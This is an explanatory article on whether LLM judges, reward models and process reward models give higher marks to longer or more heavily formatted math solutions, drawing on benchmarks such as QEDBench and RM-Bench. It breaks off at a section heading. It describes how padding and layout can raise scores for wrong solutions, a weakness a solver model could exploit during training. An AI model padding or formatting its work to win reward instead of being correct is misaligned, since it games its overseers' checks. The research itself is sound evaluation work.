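# Length, verbosity and formatting bias when models grade math solutions

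## What is length and formatting bias in graded mathematics, and how can it be shown?

An automatic grader has a length bias if it scores the same mathematics differently when the solution is written at greater or shorter length. It has a formatting bias if its score for the same mathematics changes with the layout, such as typeset formulas, headings or numbered steps. These biases now matter in practice because language models do marking that people or answer keys used to do. They mark written proofs, pick one solution out of several candidates (best-of-n selection), and supply the reward from which another model, the solver, learns to write solutions. In each of these uses, a score that rises with length favours wordy solutions over better ones.

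Proving that a grader has such a bias takes some care, because a longer solution is sometimes also a better one.

### Four kinds of grader

Take the equation $2(x+3)=16$ and a solution in three steps:

1. Expand the bracket: $2x+6=16$.
2. Subtract 6 from both sides: $2x=10$.
3. Divide both sides by 2: $x=5$.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to mark a solution or to choose the better of two. Given these three lines and a marking scheme, it writes a short assessment and then a mark. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven such judges mark more than 1,300 university-level proofs against written rubrics.

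A reward model returns a bare number for the whole solution, say 3.1, with no comment. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as the better. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, give the training loss, where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

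$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)\big]$$

The loss falls as the chosen answers score further above the rejected ones, whatever the reason for the gap. Saito and colleagues found that people tended to choose the longer conversation in HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices between chatbot conversations, so a model trained on this data can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

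A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In the construction that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, describe, the model takes in the problem and every step up to the current one. The score then comes from the model's raw outputs for two tokens (units of text), "+" for correct and "-" for incorrect:

$$r = \frac{e^{l_+}}{e^{l_+}+e^{l_-}}$$

The score is a softmax over two options, so it depends only on the gap between their outputs. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Any wording that widens the gap raises the score, whether or not it is relevant to the algebra.

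A verifier compares only the final answer with a known one, here 5 with 5. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) took the boxed answer from each solution and compared it with the key in SymPy, a computer algebra library, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. Length has little effect on this kind of grader. Layout can still affect it, because the program has to find the answer first. Extraction failed on 2.4% of the solutions, which the researchers then resolved by hand. Because it doesn't check the argument, a verifier also passes a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

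The PRM also needs an aggregation rule to turn its step scores into a score for the whole solution. Suppose it gave the three steps above scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95.

| Rule | What it does | Score of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Adds the step scores | 2.65 |
| Mean | Averages them | 0.88 |
| Product | Multiplies them | 0.68 |
| Minimum | Keeps the lowest | 0.80 |
| Last step | Keeps the final one | 0.95 |

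One variant, the geometric mean, corrects the product for the number of steps. Another, the sum of log-probabilities, is one of the rules in *MM-PRM* (2025) and ranks solutions exactly as the product does.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what a step score means. If it is the probability that this one step is right, the product or the minimum is reasonable, according to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). But many PRMs learn from Monte Carlo estimates, where a model continues the solution from a given step many times and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Each score is then already a forecast for the whole solution, and multiplying forecasts that depend on one another makes little sense, so the same paper recommends using the last step's score. In the experiments in *Scaling LLM Test-Time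 Compute Optimally* (2024), the last step's score also worked best for a PRM trained on such labels, although earlier work had found the minimum best.

The rule for combining step scores can change the winning solution on many problems. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) combined the same step scores from a Qwen PRM using the product and the geometric mean. The two rules picked different solutions on 216 of 500 competition problems, yet ended with almost the same number of right answers, 372 and 369. A claim that a PRM has a length bias therefore applies to the PRM together with its rule. Padding affects the rules differently, which matters most when a solver trains against them.

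### Bias as a claim about causes

Zheng and colleagues define length bias in a PRM as the undesired change in its output when the length of a step varies while its meaning and correctness stay fixed. The same definition serves for the other graders. For formatting bias, put layout in the place of length. Either way the claim concerns something that did not happen, namely the score that this same solution would have received had someone written it at greater length or in a different layout. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write such a claim as an average treatment effect, the quantity that a medical trial estimates for a drug:

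$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the problem, $R$ is the score, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are long and short versions of the same solution that differ only in length. Ordinary data contain only one version of each solution.

A lenient grader is not necessarily biased under this definition. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%. This grade inflation would be length bias only if it grew with the length of the proof.

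Zheng and colleagues draw the causes as a graph with two routes from a step to its score:

- step → correctness → score (the wanted route)
- step → length → score (the unwanted route)

They add a node for noise, such as fluency, which also affects the score but which they consider minor. Both routes start with what someone writes in a step, which determines its length and whether it is correct. Length and correctness can therefore rise together without either affecting the other, and length will then rise with the score even if the grader responds only to correctness.

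The graph also yields a recipe for separating the routes. Leave out the noise, and write $P(c,\ell)$ for the score of a step with correctness $c$ and length $\ell$, with a star for a fixed reference value. The total effect of both is $P(c,\ell)-P(c^*,\ell^*)$. The effect of length alone, with correctness at its reference value, is $P(c^*,\ell)-P(c^*,\ell^*)$. Subtract the second from the first and what remains is

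$$P(c,\ell)-P(c^*,\ell),$$

the difference that correctness makes at the length the step actually has.

Length can still be relevant to a mark. A proof that announces an induction but omits the inductive step is short because the argument is missing, and it should lose marks. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. Zheng's deletion tests show the same thing for whole solutions. Removing a necessary step leaves a gap in the derivation, and a careful judge should deduct marks for it. The final answer can remain correct, in which case a verifier would not detect the gap. Removing a restatement also shortens the solution but should not lower the mark.

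How much a solution may leave out depends on the marking standard. Without its second line, the algebra above jumps from $2x+6=16$ to $x=5$, which a school teacher might object to but hardly any mathematician would. Gonzalez and colleagues used two rubrics that differ on this point. Their course rubric calls for step-by-step derivations, while their expert rubric allows a step to stay implicit if it is trivial to a specialist. A lower mark for a terse proof could be right under the course rubric and wrong under the expert one, so anyone testing for length bias has to state the rubric and keep to it.

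In fairness research, a common requirement called demographic parity is that two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Saito and colleagues reject this as a way to measure length bias because length, unlike gender or race, should count for something in evaluating an answer.

### What existing solutions can show

The weakest evidence for a bias is a plain correlation between length and score. Comparing long and short solutions that are equally correct gives stronger evidence. The strongest comes from matched rewrites, which change a solution's length or layout but keep the mathematics the same.

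An experiment by Saito and colleagues on creative writing shows why a correlation between length and preference is not enough to establish bias. They used one model to generate 100 answers to each of three prompts, then had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers, showing it each pair in both orders. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. They declined to call this a bias because the longer answers might have been better.

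A grader can pass long solutions more often than short ones even when length has no effect on its grading. Suppose it marks 100 long solutions, of which 80 are correct, and 100 short ones, of which 50 are correct. It passes 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, whatever their length. It therefore passes 76 long solutions (72 correct and 4 wrong) and 55 short ones (45 correct and 10 wrong). The pass rates differ by 21 percentage points because more of the long solutions are correct.

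If the grader passed 40% of the long wrong solutions instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged, it would have a length bias.

| Solutions passed | Unbiased grader | Biased grader |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct (80) | 72 (90%) | 72 (90%) |
| Long, wrong (20) | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) |
| All long (100) | 76 | 80 |
| Short, correct (50) | 45 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Short, wrong (50) | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
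| All short (100) | 55 | 55 |

The bias widens the overall gap from 21 points to 25, but the pass rates of 80% for long solutions and 55% for short ones don't show how much of that gap is deserved. The bias is visible only among wrong solutions, where the grader passes 40% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. Among correct solutions, it passes 90% at both lengths. Overall accuracy would be misleading because it makes the biased grader look more even-handed. The biased grader is right on 84% of long solutions and 85% of short ones, while the unbiased grader is right on 88% and 85%. A regression that removes everything associated with length would also remove the deserved part of the gap.

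Padding is more likely to raise the marks of wrong solutions than of correct ones. Correct solutions that already pass nine times in ten have little room to gain. Wrong solutions have plenty, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to steps that are plausible but false. The example also shows a weakness in the subtraction that follows from the causal graph. If the reference value is the biased grader's pass rate for wrong work of the same length, subtracting it leaves 50 points for long correct work (90 minus 40) and 70 for short correct work (90 minus 20). The correction therefore creates a length effect among correct solutions, where the original marks had none.

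Saito and colleagues used a similar idea to measure bias when a judge compares two answers, with human choices as the standard. They take the judge's error rate where people preferred the shorter answer and subtract its error rate where people preferred the longer one, so zero means no bias on this measure. On the chatbot conversations, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The measure accounts for which answer is longer but not by how much, and they warn that it can be near zero even when a judge behaves quite differently on slightly longer and much longer answers.

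Comparing long and short solutions that are all labelled correct can still mislead. If "correct" means only that the final answer matches, the long solutions may be complete while some of the short ones have gaps, and the long ones would then deserve higher marks. The long solutions may also come from different problems, which may differ in difficulty. Zheng paired deletions of necessary steps with deletions of redundant ones, matching them on benchmark, difficulty, and the position and length of the deleted step. The pairs were mostly across different questions, and Zheng cautions that such matching cannot by itself remove every difference in meaning or difficulty. Comparisons of this sort, even if a study calls them "matched", are much weaker evidence than comparing two versions of the same solution.

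Small samples are also a problem. In the example, all the evidence against the grader comes from 20 long wrong solutions. The standard error of the 20-point difference is about 12 points, so a real study of this size could not rule out chance.

### Matched rewrites

A matched rewrite supplies a second version of the same solution, which ordinary data lack. The experimenter takes one solution, changes its length or layout, has the grader score both versions and subtracts one score from the other. The problem, method and difficulty are the same in both versions, but the experimenter still has to check that the rewrite did not change the mathematics.

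Zheng and colleagues lengthened solutions in two ways. First, they duplicated the text of each step. This doesn't change the mathematics, though a marker who values clarity might fairly deduct marks for the repetition. Second, they had a DeepSeek model rewrite each step to be slightly longer, with instructions to keep the same number of steps and leave any mistakes in place. When they checked 300 pairs by hand, 95.3% passed.

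The instruction about mistakes matters because if the rewriting model corrected one, the longer version would deserve a higher score, and the experiment would wrongly count the increase as length bias. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a verbose rewrite in which the solution starts from $8x=12$, divides both sides by 4 and concludes that $x=3$, when $x$ is 1.5. The longer version reaches the same wrong value, so both solutions are wrong, as the 200-solution example requires.

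Language models do make such repairs unasked. Reber and colleagues planted typing errors in film reviews and asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel, but it also fixed the spelling. One review's reward model score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 and stayed there when GPT-4o changed the opening back, so the increase came from the spelling. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For length, one would lengthen a short solution, shorten the result again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Side effects that occur in both rewrites then cancel.

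On several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That is a serious warning for anyone who relies on correlations, but their texts were film reviews and general questions and answers. The method also assumes that a rewrite's side effects are the same whether it lengthens or shortens the text, which is doubtful for mathematics. A model may well supply a missing justification when it lengthens a proof, and it may drop a necessary one when it shortens a proof, and these two errors add up.

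Someone therefore has to read the rewrites. Shihab and colleagues had three annotators examine 500 altered solutions without knowing how each had been altered. The annotators rejected 3.6% of the solutions with added redundant steps and 11.3% of those with reordered steps. Reordering changes more than the presentation when it puts a step before a result that the step uses. Typesetting can also change the mathematics. To turn "1/2x" into a stacked fraction, a rewriting model has to decide whether the $x$ belongs in the denominator, and the wrong choice changes the problem.

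Tiwari and colleagues left most of the checking to GPT-4o, the model that had also written the alterations, and inspected by hand the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5. This catches gross failures, but errors that move the score less can get through, and the manual check can remove only large effects.

Even clean pairs need the right summary. Shihab and colleagues separate the average change in score from the loss of correlation between score and correctness. If padding lifts every score by 0.1, the ranking of solutions survives, although a fixed pass mark now lets more wrong work through. If padding pushes scores up and down at random, the average stays put and the ranking suffers. They show that noise unrelated to both score and correctness multiplies the correlation by

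$$\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_\eta^2}},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the original scores and $\sigma_\eta$ that of the noise. With equal spreads the factor is 0.71. An average effect of zero is thus compatible with a grader that has become noticeably worse at its job.

An average can also understate a bias that affects only wrong solutions. If each of the 200 solutions in the example had a short and a long version, the biased grader's pass rate would differ between versions by 20 percentage points on the 70 wrong solutions and not at all on the 130 correct ones. The average difference across all 200 would be 7 points, and it would be smaller in a sample with fewer wrong solutions.

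## Do LLM judges give higher marks to longer or more LaTeX-heavy proofs?

Gonzalez and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how LLM judges respond to a proof's appearance. Two of their judges gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser LaTeX, and a third did not. They also examined length but published no figures for it. Other studies find that verdicts on mathematical work partly follow its style and predictability, but these studies do not separate length from correctness.

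### How far the judges' marks exceed the experts'

Gonzalez and colleagues took 272 proof problems from sources such as graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, reworded them by hand and had five models solve them: GPT-5 Pro, o3-deep-research, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The possible marks were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. The experts were told to give full marks to any complete proof, whatever its method.

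The seven judges used the same scale. They marked every proof under both the expert rubric and the course rubric, while the human experts used only the expert one. Most of the judges were too generous:

| Judge | Mean score above the experts', all subjects | Largest excess in one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.106 | +0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.083 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.060 | – |
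| GPT-5.2 Pro | +0.035 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | +0.18 |

(A dash means that the paper's text gives no number.)

The +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick is the excess of its pass rate over the experts' in combinatorics alone. The pass rates published for that subject are all multiples of one eleventh, so the figure may be based on as few as 11 problems, or 55 proofs. The excess could also arise without any special weakness in combinatorics, because Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. A judge that passes 75% of bad proofs and 97% of good ones in every subject would exceed the experts' pass rate by only 1 percentage point where 95% of the proofs are good, but by 44 points where 40% are good. Combinatorics was among the solvers' worst subjects, so a lenient judge had more bad proofs to pass. GPT-5.2 Pro had the smallest overall excess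 of the judges in the table and still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

In complex analysis, some judges were harsher than the experts. DeepSeek-V3 marked 0.14 lower on average and Grok 4 marked 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think these judges deducted marks for steps that experts routinely leave implicit, for instance in standard contour integrals. If so, the judges were penalising concise proofs under a rubric that permits concision, which would be a length bias. But these averages don't show which proofs lost marks, and they may rest on very few proofs. Of the 214 problems that the researchers could classify by whether a solution was available online, only six were in complex analysis.

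### The correlation with LaTeX density

A proof with many symbols, equations and commands can look rigorous even if its logic is broken. Gonzalez and colleagues used LaTeX density as a proxy for this kind of appearance and correlated it with the scores that the judges gave. They published the result for three of the seven judges:

| Judge | Correlation with density ($r$) | Share of variance ($r^2$) | p-value |
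|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.169 | 2.9% | below 0.0001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.157 | 2.5% | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.036 | 0.1% | 0.065 |

They give no coefficient for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4 or DeepSeek-V3, and no length coefficient for any judge. Density can't stand in for length, because a long proof may be mostly prose.

LaTeX density has a correlation of 0.169 with Qwen 2.5 Max's scores, so a straight-line relation with density accounts for about 3% (0.169 squared) of the variation in those scores. A proof that is one standard deviation denser than average scores 0.169 standard deviations higher. The experts' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.28. If Qwen's varied as much, the difference would be about 0.05, or a third of the step from 0.75 to 0.9.

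The small p-values rule out chance but overstate the evidence. A correlation of −0.036 with a p-value of 0.065 implies about 2,600 scores, nearly twice the number of proofs, so the researchers probably pooled the marks from the two rubrics. Two marks that one judge gives to the same proof are not independent. The positive correlations would still be significant if each proof were counted once. With 1,360 independent scores, the 95% interval around 0.169 would run from about 0.12 to 0.22.

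A bigger problem is that these correlations do not control for proof quality, and denser proofs may be better. Solutions to differential equations tend to be full of formulas, and the experts passed every such solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They passed only 27.3% of its proofs in combinatorics, where arguments often use more prose. Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for the experts' scores when they tested whether judges favour solvers from their own model family, but not when they calculated the correlations with density.

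The missing number is the correlation between density and the experts' scores. One can still work out what different values would imply. Write $j$ for the judge's score, $d$ for density and $h$ for the experts' score. The partial correlation, which estimates how $j$ and $d$ are related among proofs with the same $h$, is

$$r_{jd\cdot h}=\frac{r_{jd}-r_{jh}\,r_{hd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{jh}^2)(1-r_{hd}^2)}}.$$

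Llama 4 Maverick's scores correlate with the experts' at about 0.50 and GPT-5.2 Pro's at 0.69. Putting these into the formula gives:

| Assumed correlation between density and experts' scores | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0 | +0.18 | −0.05 |
| +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.15 |
| +0.31 | 0.00 | −0.36 |

Llama 4 Maverick seems to reward dense LaTeX a little, while GPT-5.2 Pro seems close to neutral or mildly averse to it. Llama 4 Maverick's result could be explained without bias if density and quality were correlated at 0.31. But GPT-5.2 Pro marked the same proofs and agrees more closely with the experts, so its scores should then also show a clear positive correlation with density. They show no such correlation, so GPT-5.2 Pro would have to be strongly biased against dense LaTeX, which seems less likely.

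That is still an inference from existing proofs, in which LaTeX density may be correlated with other features that affect the score, such as named theorems or numbered lemmas. Grading versions of the same proof that differ only in typesetting would show whether the typesetting itself affects the score.

*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), a reply to the benchmark, overstates the benchmark's findings when it says they show that judges reward authoritative-looking LaTeX over correctness. Even for Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed with the experts least, the experts' score accounts for about 25% of the variation in its marks, ten times as much as LaTeX density does.

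### What the judges wrote about their marks

Some judges' comments praised the structure of proofs that were flawed or irrelevant. On a graph theory problem, every solver failed to use the assumption that the graph is connected, which the result requires. The experts gave 0.5, while one Claude judge gave 0.9 and called the proof well structured. On a question about minimum spanning trees, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 submitted a proof about an unrelated partition problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.25 for being coherent and logically structured. GPT-5.2 Pro also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to some outputs that contained only the restated problem and an error message.

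In other cases the judge found the error but still gave generous marks. One analysis problem required a function that lies in $L^p$ and in no other $L^q$. GPT-5.2 Pro found that one solution's construction fails because its function also lies in $L^q$ for every $q<p$, but awarded 0.5 for partial progress. Giving too much credit after finding an error is a different problem from being misled by layout.

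These comments are weak evidence of what caused the scores. Gonzalez and colleagues had each judge return only a number, then asked for a justification in a second prompt. Praise for a proof's structure may therefore rationalise a score that had another cause. The examples also come from a search for disagreements, so they don't show how often a polished appearance changes a mark.

The benchmark includes some long, bad proofs. An expert gave 0 to a combinatorics proof by o3-deep-research, calling it extremely verbose and noting that it went in circles before assuming its conclusion. Testing for length bias would require comparing the LLM judges' marks for such proofs with their marks for short proofs that fail in the same way.

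### Style and predictability

Judges might also respond to a writing style that has little to do with LaTeX. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had eight open models answer three sets of mathematics problems with known final answers. The same models then judged the answers in pairs. A judge could decide that both answers, neither, or only one was correct, and it saw each pair in both orders.

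The judges did much better when the correct answer came from the stronger model. On competition problems that Qwen 2.5 14B got right and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B got wrong, Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly in 94.6% of cases. On school word problems where Gemma was right and Qwen wrong, it judged correctly in 15% of cases, though there were only 20. Across all pairs of models, the gap in ability between the two solvers accounted for more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

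Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models mislead the judge by writing more convincingly. That is possible, but the judge may instead work out the answer itself and make the same mistake as the stronger model. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own wrong answers to competition problems against correct ones by Gemma 2 2B, it chose the correct answer in only 14.5% of 62 cases. A weak model may also reach the correct answer to a hard problem through bad reasoning, which would give the judge some grounds for rejecting it.

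To test for style more directly, they trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdict from the two answers. One set of features was sequences of 5 to 13 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), without the words themselves. The other was word counts, with rarer words given more weight. With either set, the classifiers correctly predicted roughly 70–75% of the verdicts.

The judges chose "both correct" in 50–55% of cases, so a program that always guessed this verdict would be right about half the time. The classifiers improved on it by 15 to 26 percentage points. Stephan and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges largely ignore the reasoning, but that doesn't follow, because the classifiers did not control for whether the answers were correct, and the features give clues to that. Vocabulary alone often distinguishes a school word problem from a competition problem. Llama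 3.1 70B solved 93% of the word problems and 47% of the competition problems, so even a perfect judge would choose "both correct" far more often on the word problems, and a classifier could learn to predict this. A fairer test would give the classifier the correctness of both answers and measure how much the style features improve its predictions.

In the same data, a simple correlation between length and score could mislead. The reference solutions average 644 characters for the competition problems and 293 for the word problems. If the models' answers follow the same pattern, longer answers will be wrong more often across the combined data, and the correlation could be negative even for a judge that rewards padding.

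A more specific candidate for what judges respond to is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Tian, Lu and colleagues, in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, found that language models tend to judge solutions with lower perplexity as correct, and they developed a training method to counter this. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big),$$

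where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Because this is an average over tokens, predictable padding lowers it. Take a solution of 100 tokens with an average surprise ($-\log p$) of 1.0, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. Add 50 tokens that restate the problem and announce what comes next, with an average surprise of 0.1. The overall average falls to 0.7 and the perplexity to 2.0, although the mathematics is the same.

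A judge that prefers predictable text could give higher marks to formulaic prose. It could also favor some kinds of layout, since the command that closes a block of equations is almost certain to appear once the block is open. This would connect the preference to both length and formatting bias, but that link is a hypothesis. Such a judge should give lower marks to a solution padded with unusual language, because the padding would raise the solution's perplexity.

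Some preference for predictable solutions is also justified, because a correct solution by a standard method is easy to predict, while a false step may be surprising. A judge with this preference is most likely to give too low a mark to a correct proof that uses an original method.

If judges favour predictable text, they should be lenient towards their own work, which they will usually find predictable. The evidence on this is mixed. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a study of competition proofs, found that three of four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 was right about its own proofs only 76.9% of the time. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no leniency. With the experts' scores held fixed, judges gave solvers from their own model family between 0.014 less and 0.033 more. Both results can hold, because models in the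 same family may write differently and a judge can be less accurate without giving higher marks.

### Testing length on proofs that people have graded

Dekoninck and colleagues built a corpus of 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school olympiads. Thirteen people, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. The researchers then ran LLM judges on 292 of the proofs.

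GPT-5, one of the best judges, agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between two human graders on proofs that both had marked. GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4% of the time, which is worse than the 64% a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct. Giving the judges a reference solution made little difference.

The judges' verdicts also helped in choosing among proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs of each problem and then judged them. About 26% of all its proofs were correct. Among the proofs it chose by marking each one separately, 36% were correct, and among those it chose through pairwise comparisons, 47% were. A judge that looked only at presentation could have done this only if presentation was a good guide to correctness. The older judges that Stephan and colleagues tested did much worse at a similar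 task. The answers they chose were, on average, at most 0.9 percentage points more accurate than those of the better of the two solvers.

A highly accurate judge could still have a length bias in its remaining errors. One way to test for this is to split the proofs that people rejected into a longer and a shorter half and compare how often the judge passes each. The 292 test proofs are too few for this test, since only about 187 are wrong, or about 93 per half. If the judge passed 11% of wrong proofs, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be nearly 5 percentage points, so only a gap of about 9 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Using the whole corpus, which has nearly 2,900 wrong proofs, would reduce the standard error to just over 1 point.

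Human marks are an imperfect standard for such a test. Dekoninck and colleagues let their graders abstain if a proof was too complex or convoluted, which may have removed some of the proofs on which a length bias would show. They also report that most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. From the rate of disagreement, they estimate that a single grader is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that graders make mistakes independently. If errors are harder to spot in long proofs, two graders may miss the same one, and the true error rate will be higher for those proofs. An LLM judge that also missed the error would look accurate, so the test can detect only length bias that the judge does not share with human graders.

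Checking final answers cannot replace human grading of proofs, because a model can reach the correct answer without a valid proof. On problems with known final answers, requiring a valid proof in addition to the correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### When clarity and concision belong in the mark

Whether a judge's response to presentation counts as a bias also depends on the marking standard. Gonzalez and colleagues developed their expert rubrics from a template that reserves a full mark for proofs that, among other things, are easy to follow. Some of the experts commented on style. One gave 0.75 to an algebra proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and complained of childish writing and a boxed conclusion, as well as missing justifications. A judge that gives a slightly higher mark to a clearly laid-out proof may therefore be applying the rubric. The same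 behaviour would be harder to defend in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, where the only criterion was correctness.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measure the quality of a proof separately from its correctness. They compare two models on a problem only if both have solved it, because they found that models often write elegant-looking but false proofs when they fail. Good exposition therefore can't make up for an error. For concision, they ask a strong model to shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, and compute

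$$C(p)=\frac{|p|}{|\tilde p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the number of English words in the original and $|\tilde p|$ the number in the shortened version. A 900-word proof that shrinks to 300 words has a ratio of 3, while one that shrinks only to 750 has a ratio of 1.2. If the two ratios differ by more than a tenth of the larger, the proof with the lower ratio counts as more concise.

This would be a better variable than raw length for studying judges, because it separates padding from length the argument needs. But the model that shortens the proof may remove a step that some readers need. Counting only words also ignores formulas, so a proof can seem less padded if its author replaces sentences with symbols.

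Solvers differ a good deal in wordiness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as wordy as necessary, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise ones. Most of the quality measures were only weakly correlated with accuracy. In a benchmark with several solvers, a judge that appears to prefer longer proofs could actually prefer one solver's style, and the comparison has to allow for that.

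Petrov and colleagues treat concision as better only in some cases, since a student may need steps that an expert can fill in. They also found that a prompt can make a model write more concisely, but that this often moderately reduces correctness. Asking a solver for a new, shorter proof is therefore a poor way to test a judge for length bias, since the shorter proof may deserve a lower mark.

Concision matters even when a proof is known to be correct. A program can check a proof written in Lean, a formal language, and *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* argues that an LLM judge is then needed only to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one. The proof's length doesn't affect the program's verdict. But Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, point out that machine-written formal proofs can run to thousands of lines, too long for people to understand, and they train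 models to simplify them. A separate mark for concision would be useful for such proofs, because their correctness is already established.

A single mark for both correctness and exposition can hide a length bias. Suppose padding a proof leads a judge to add 0.05 for apparent rigour and deduct 0.05 for poor exposition. The total doesn't change, so a test on matched rewrites would find no effect, even though the padding raised the judge's assessment of correctness.

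## Do reward models pick the longer or better-formatted of two solutions?

Most reward models tested in 2024 picked the longer or better-formatted solution, and many picked an elaborate wrong solution over a plainer correct one. A minority preferred shorter solutions. This evidence is more direct than that on LLM judges, because the main benchmark presents every solution in several styles. Newer reward models seem less easily swayed by length and formatting, but the figures for them come mostly from general questions, not mathematics.

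### How RM-Bench works

For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer problems from MATH, a public set of high-school competition problems, several times each. For each problem, they kept one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. One problem asks where $\tan(\arccos(x^2))$ is defined. The correct solution excludes $x=0$, where the arccosine is $\pi/2$ and the tangent has no value. The wrong one treats the expression as undefined at $x^2=1$ instead and answers $[-1,1)$.

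GPT-4o's answers are detailed by default and use Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip out the Markdown to get a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that to get a short one. In the math part of the benchmark, the average lengths in tokens are:

| Style | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 319 | 321 |
| Detailed, plain text | 500 | 504 |
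| Detailed, with Markdown | 720 | 720 |

Correct and wrong solutions in the same style are almost equally long on average, so length gives little clue to which is correct.

The reward model scores all six versions, and each correct version then meets each wrong one. That makes nine comparisons for each of the 529 math items. Suppose a reward model gave the correct solution the higher score in these percentages of cases (the numbers are invented):

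| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | 64 | 40 | 26 |
| **Correct: detailed** | 82 | 66 | 45 |
| **Correct: Markdown** | 92 | 81 | 68 |

Normal accuracy is the mean of the diagonal cells, where both solutions have the same style, which gives (64 + 66 + 68)/3 = 66%. Easy accuracy is the mean of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct solution is more elaborate, which gives (82 + 92 + 81)/3 = 85%. Hard accuracy is the mean of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong solution is more elaborate, which gives (40 + 26 + 45)/3 = 37%. The average of all nine cells is 63%, which doesn't show the difference between easy and hard accuracy.

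A grader that ignored style would have the same accuracy on all three. To see what a gap means, suppose that the more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus $b$ to a solution's score, and let $d$ be the correct solution's lead when both have the same style. The correct solution then wins a Normal comparison if $d>0$, an Easy one if $d>-b$ and a Hard one if $d>b$. It follows that

$$\text{Easy}-\text{Hard}=P(-b<d\le b),$$

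which is the share of pairs where the bonus is large enough to decide the result. In the invented table it is 48%.

Hard accuracy alone cannot separate this bias from mathematical ability. A grader that can barely tell right from wrong has a Normal accuracy near 50%, and even a slight preference for elaborate solutions will push its Hard accuracy below 50%. A grader that always chose the shorter solution would score close to 100% on Hard without checking the mathematics.

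The three versions are not quite matched. A summary can omit steps that deserve credit. The Markdown versions are also 44% longer than the plain ones, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of formatting from that of length. The missing steps matter less for Hard accuracy, because even a terse solution with the right answer should normally beat one with a wrong answer.

### The results in mathematics

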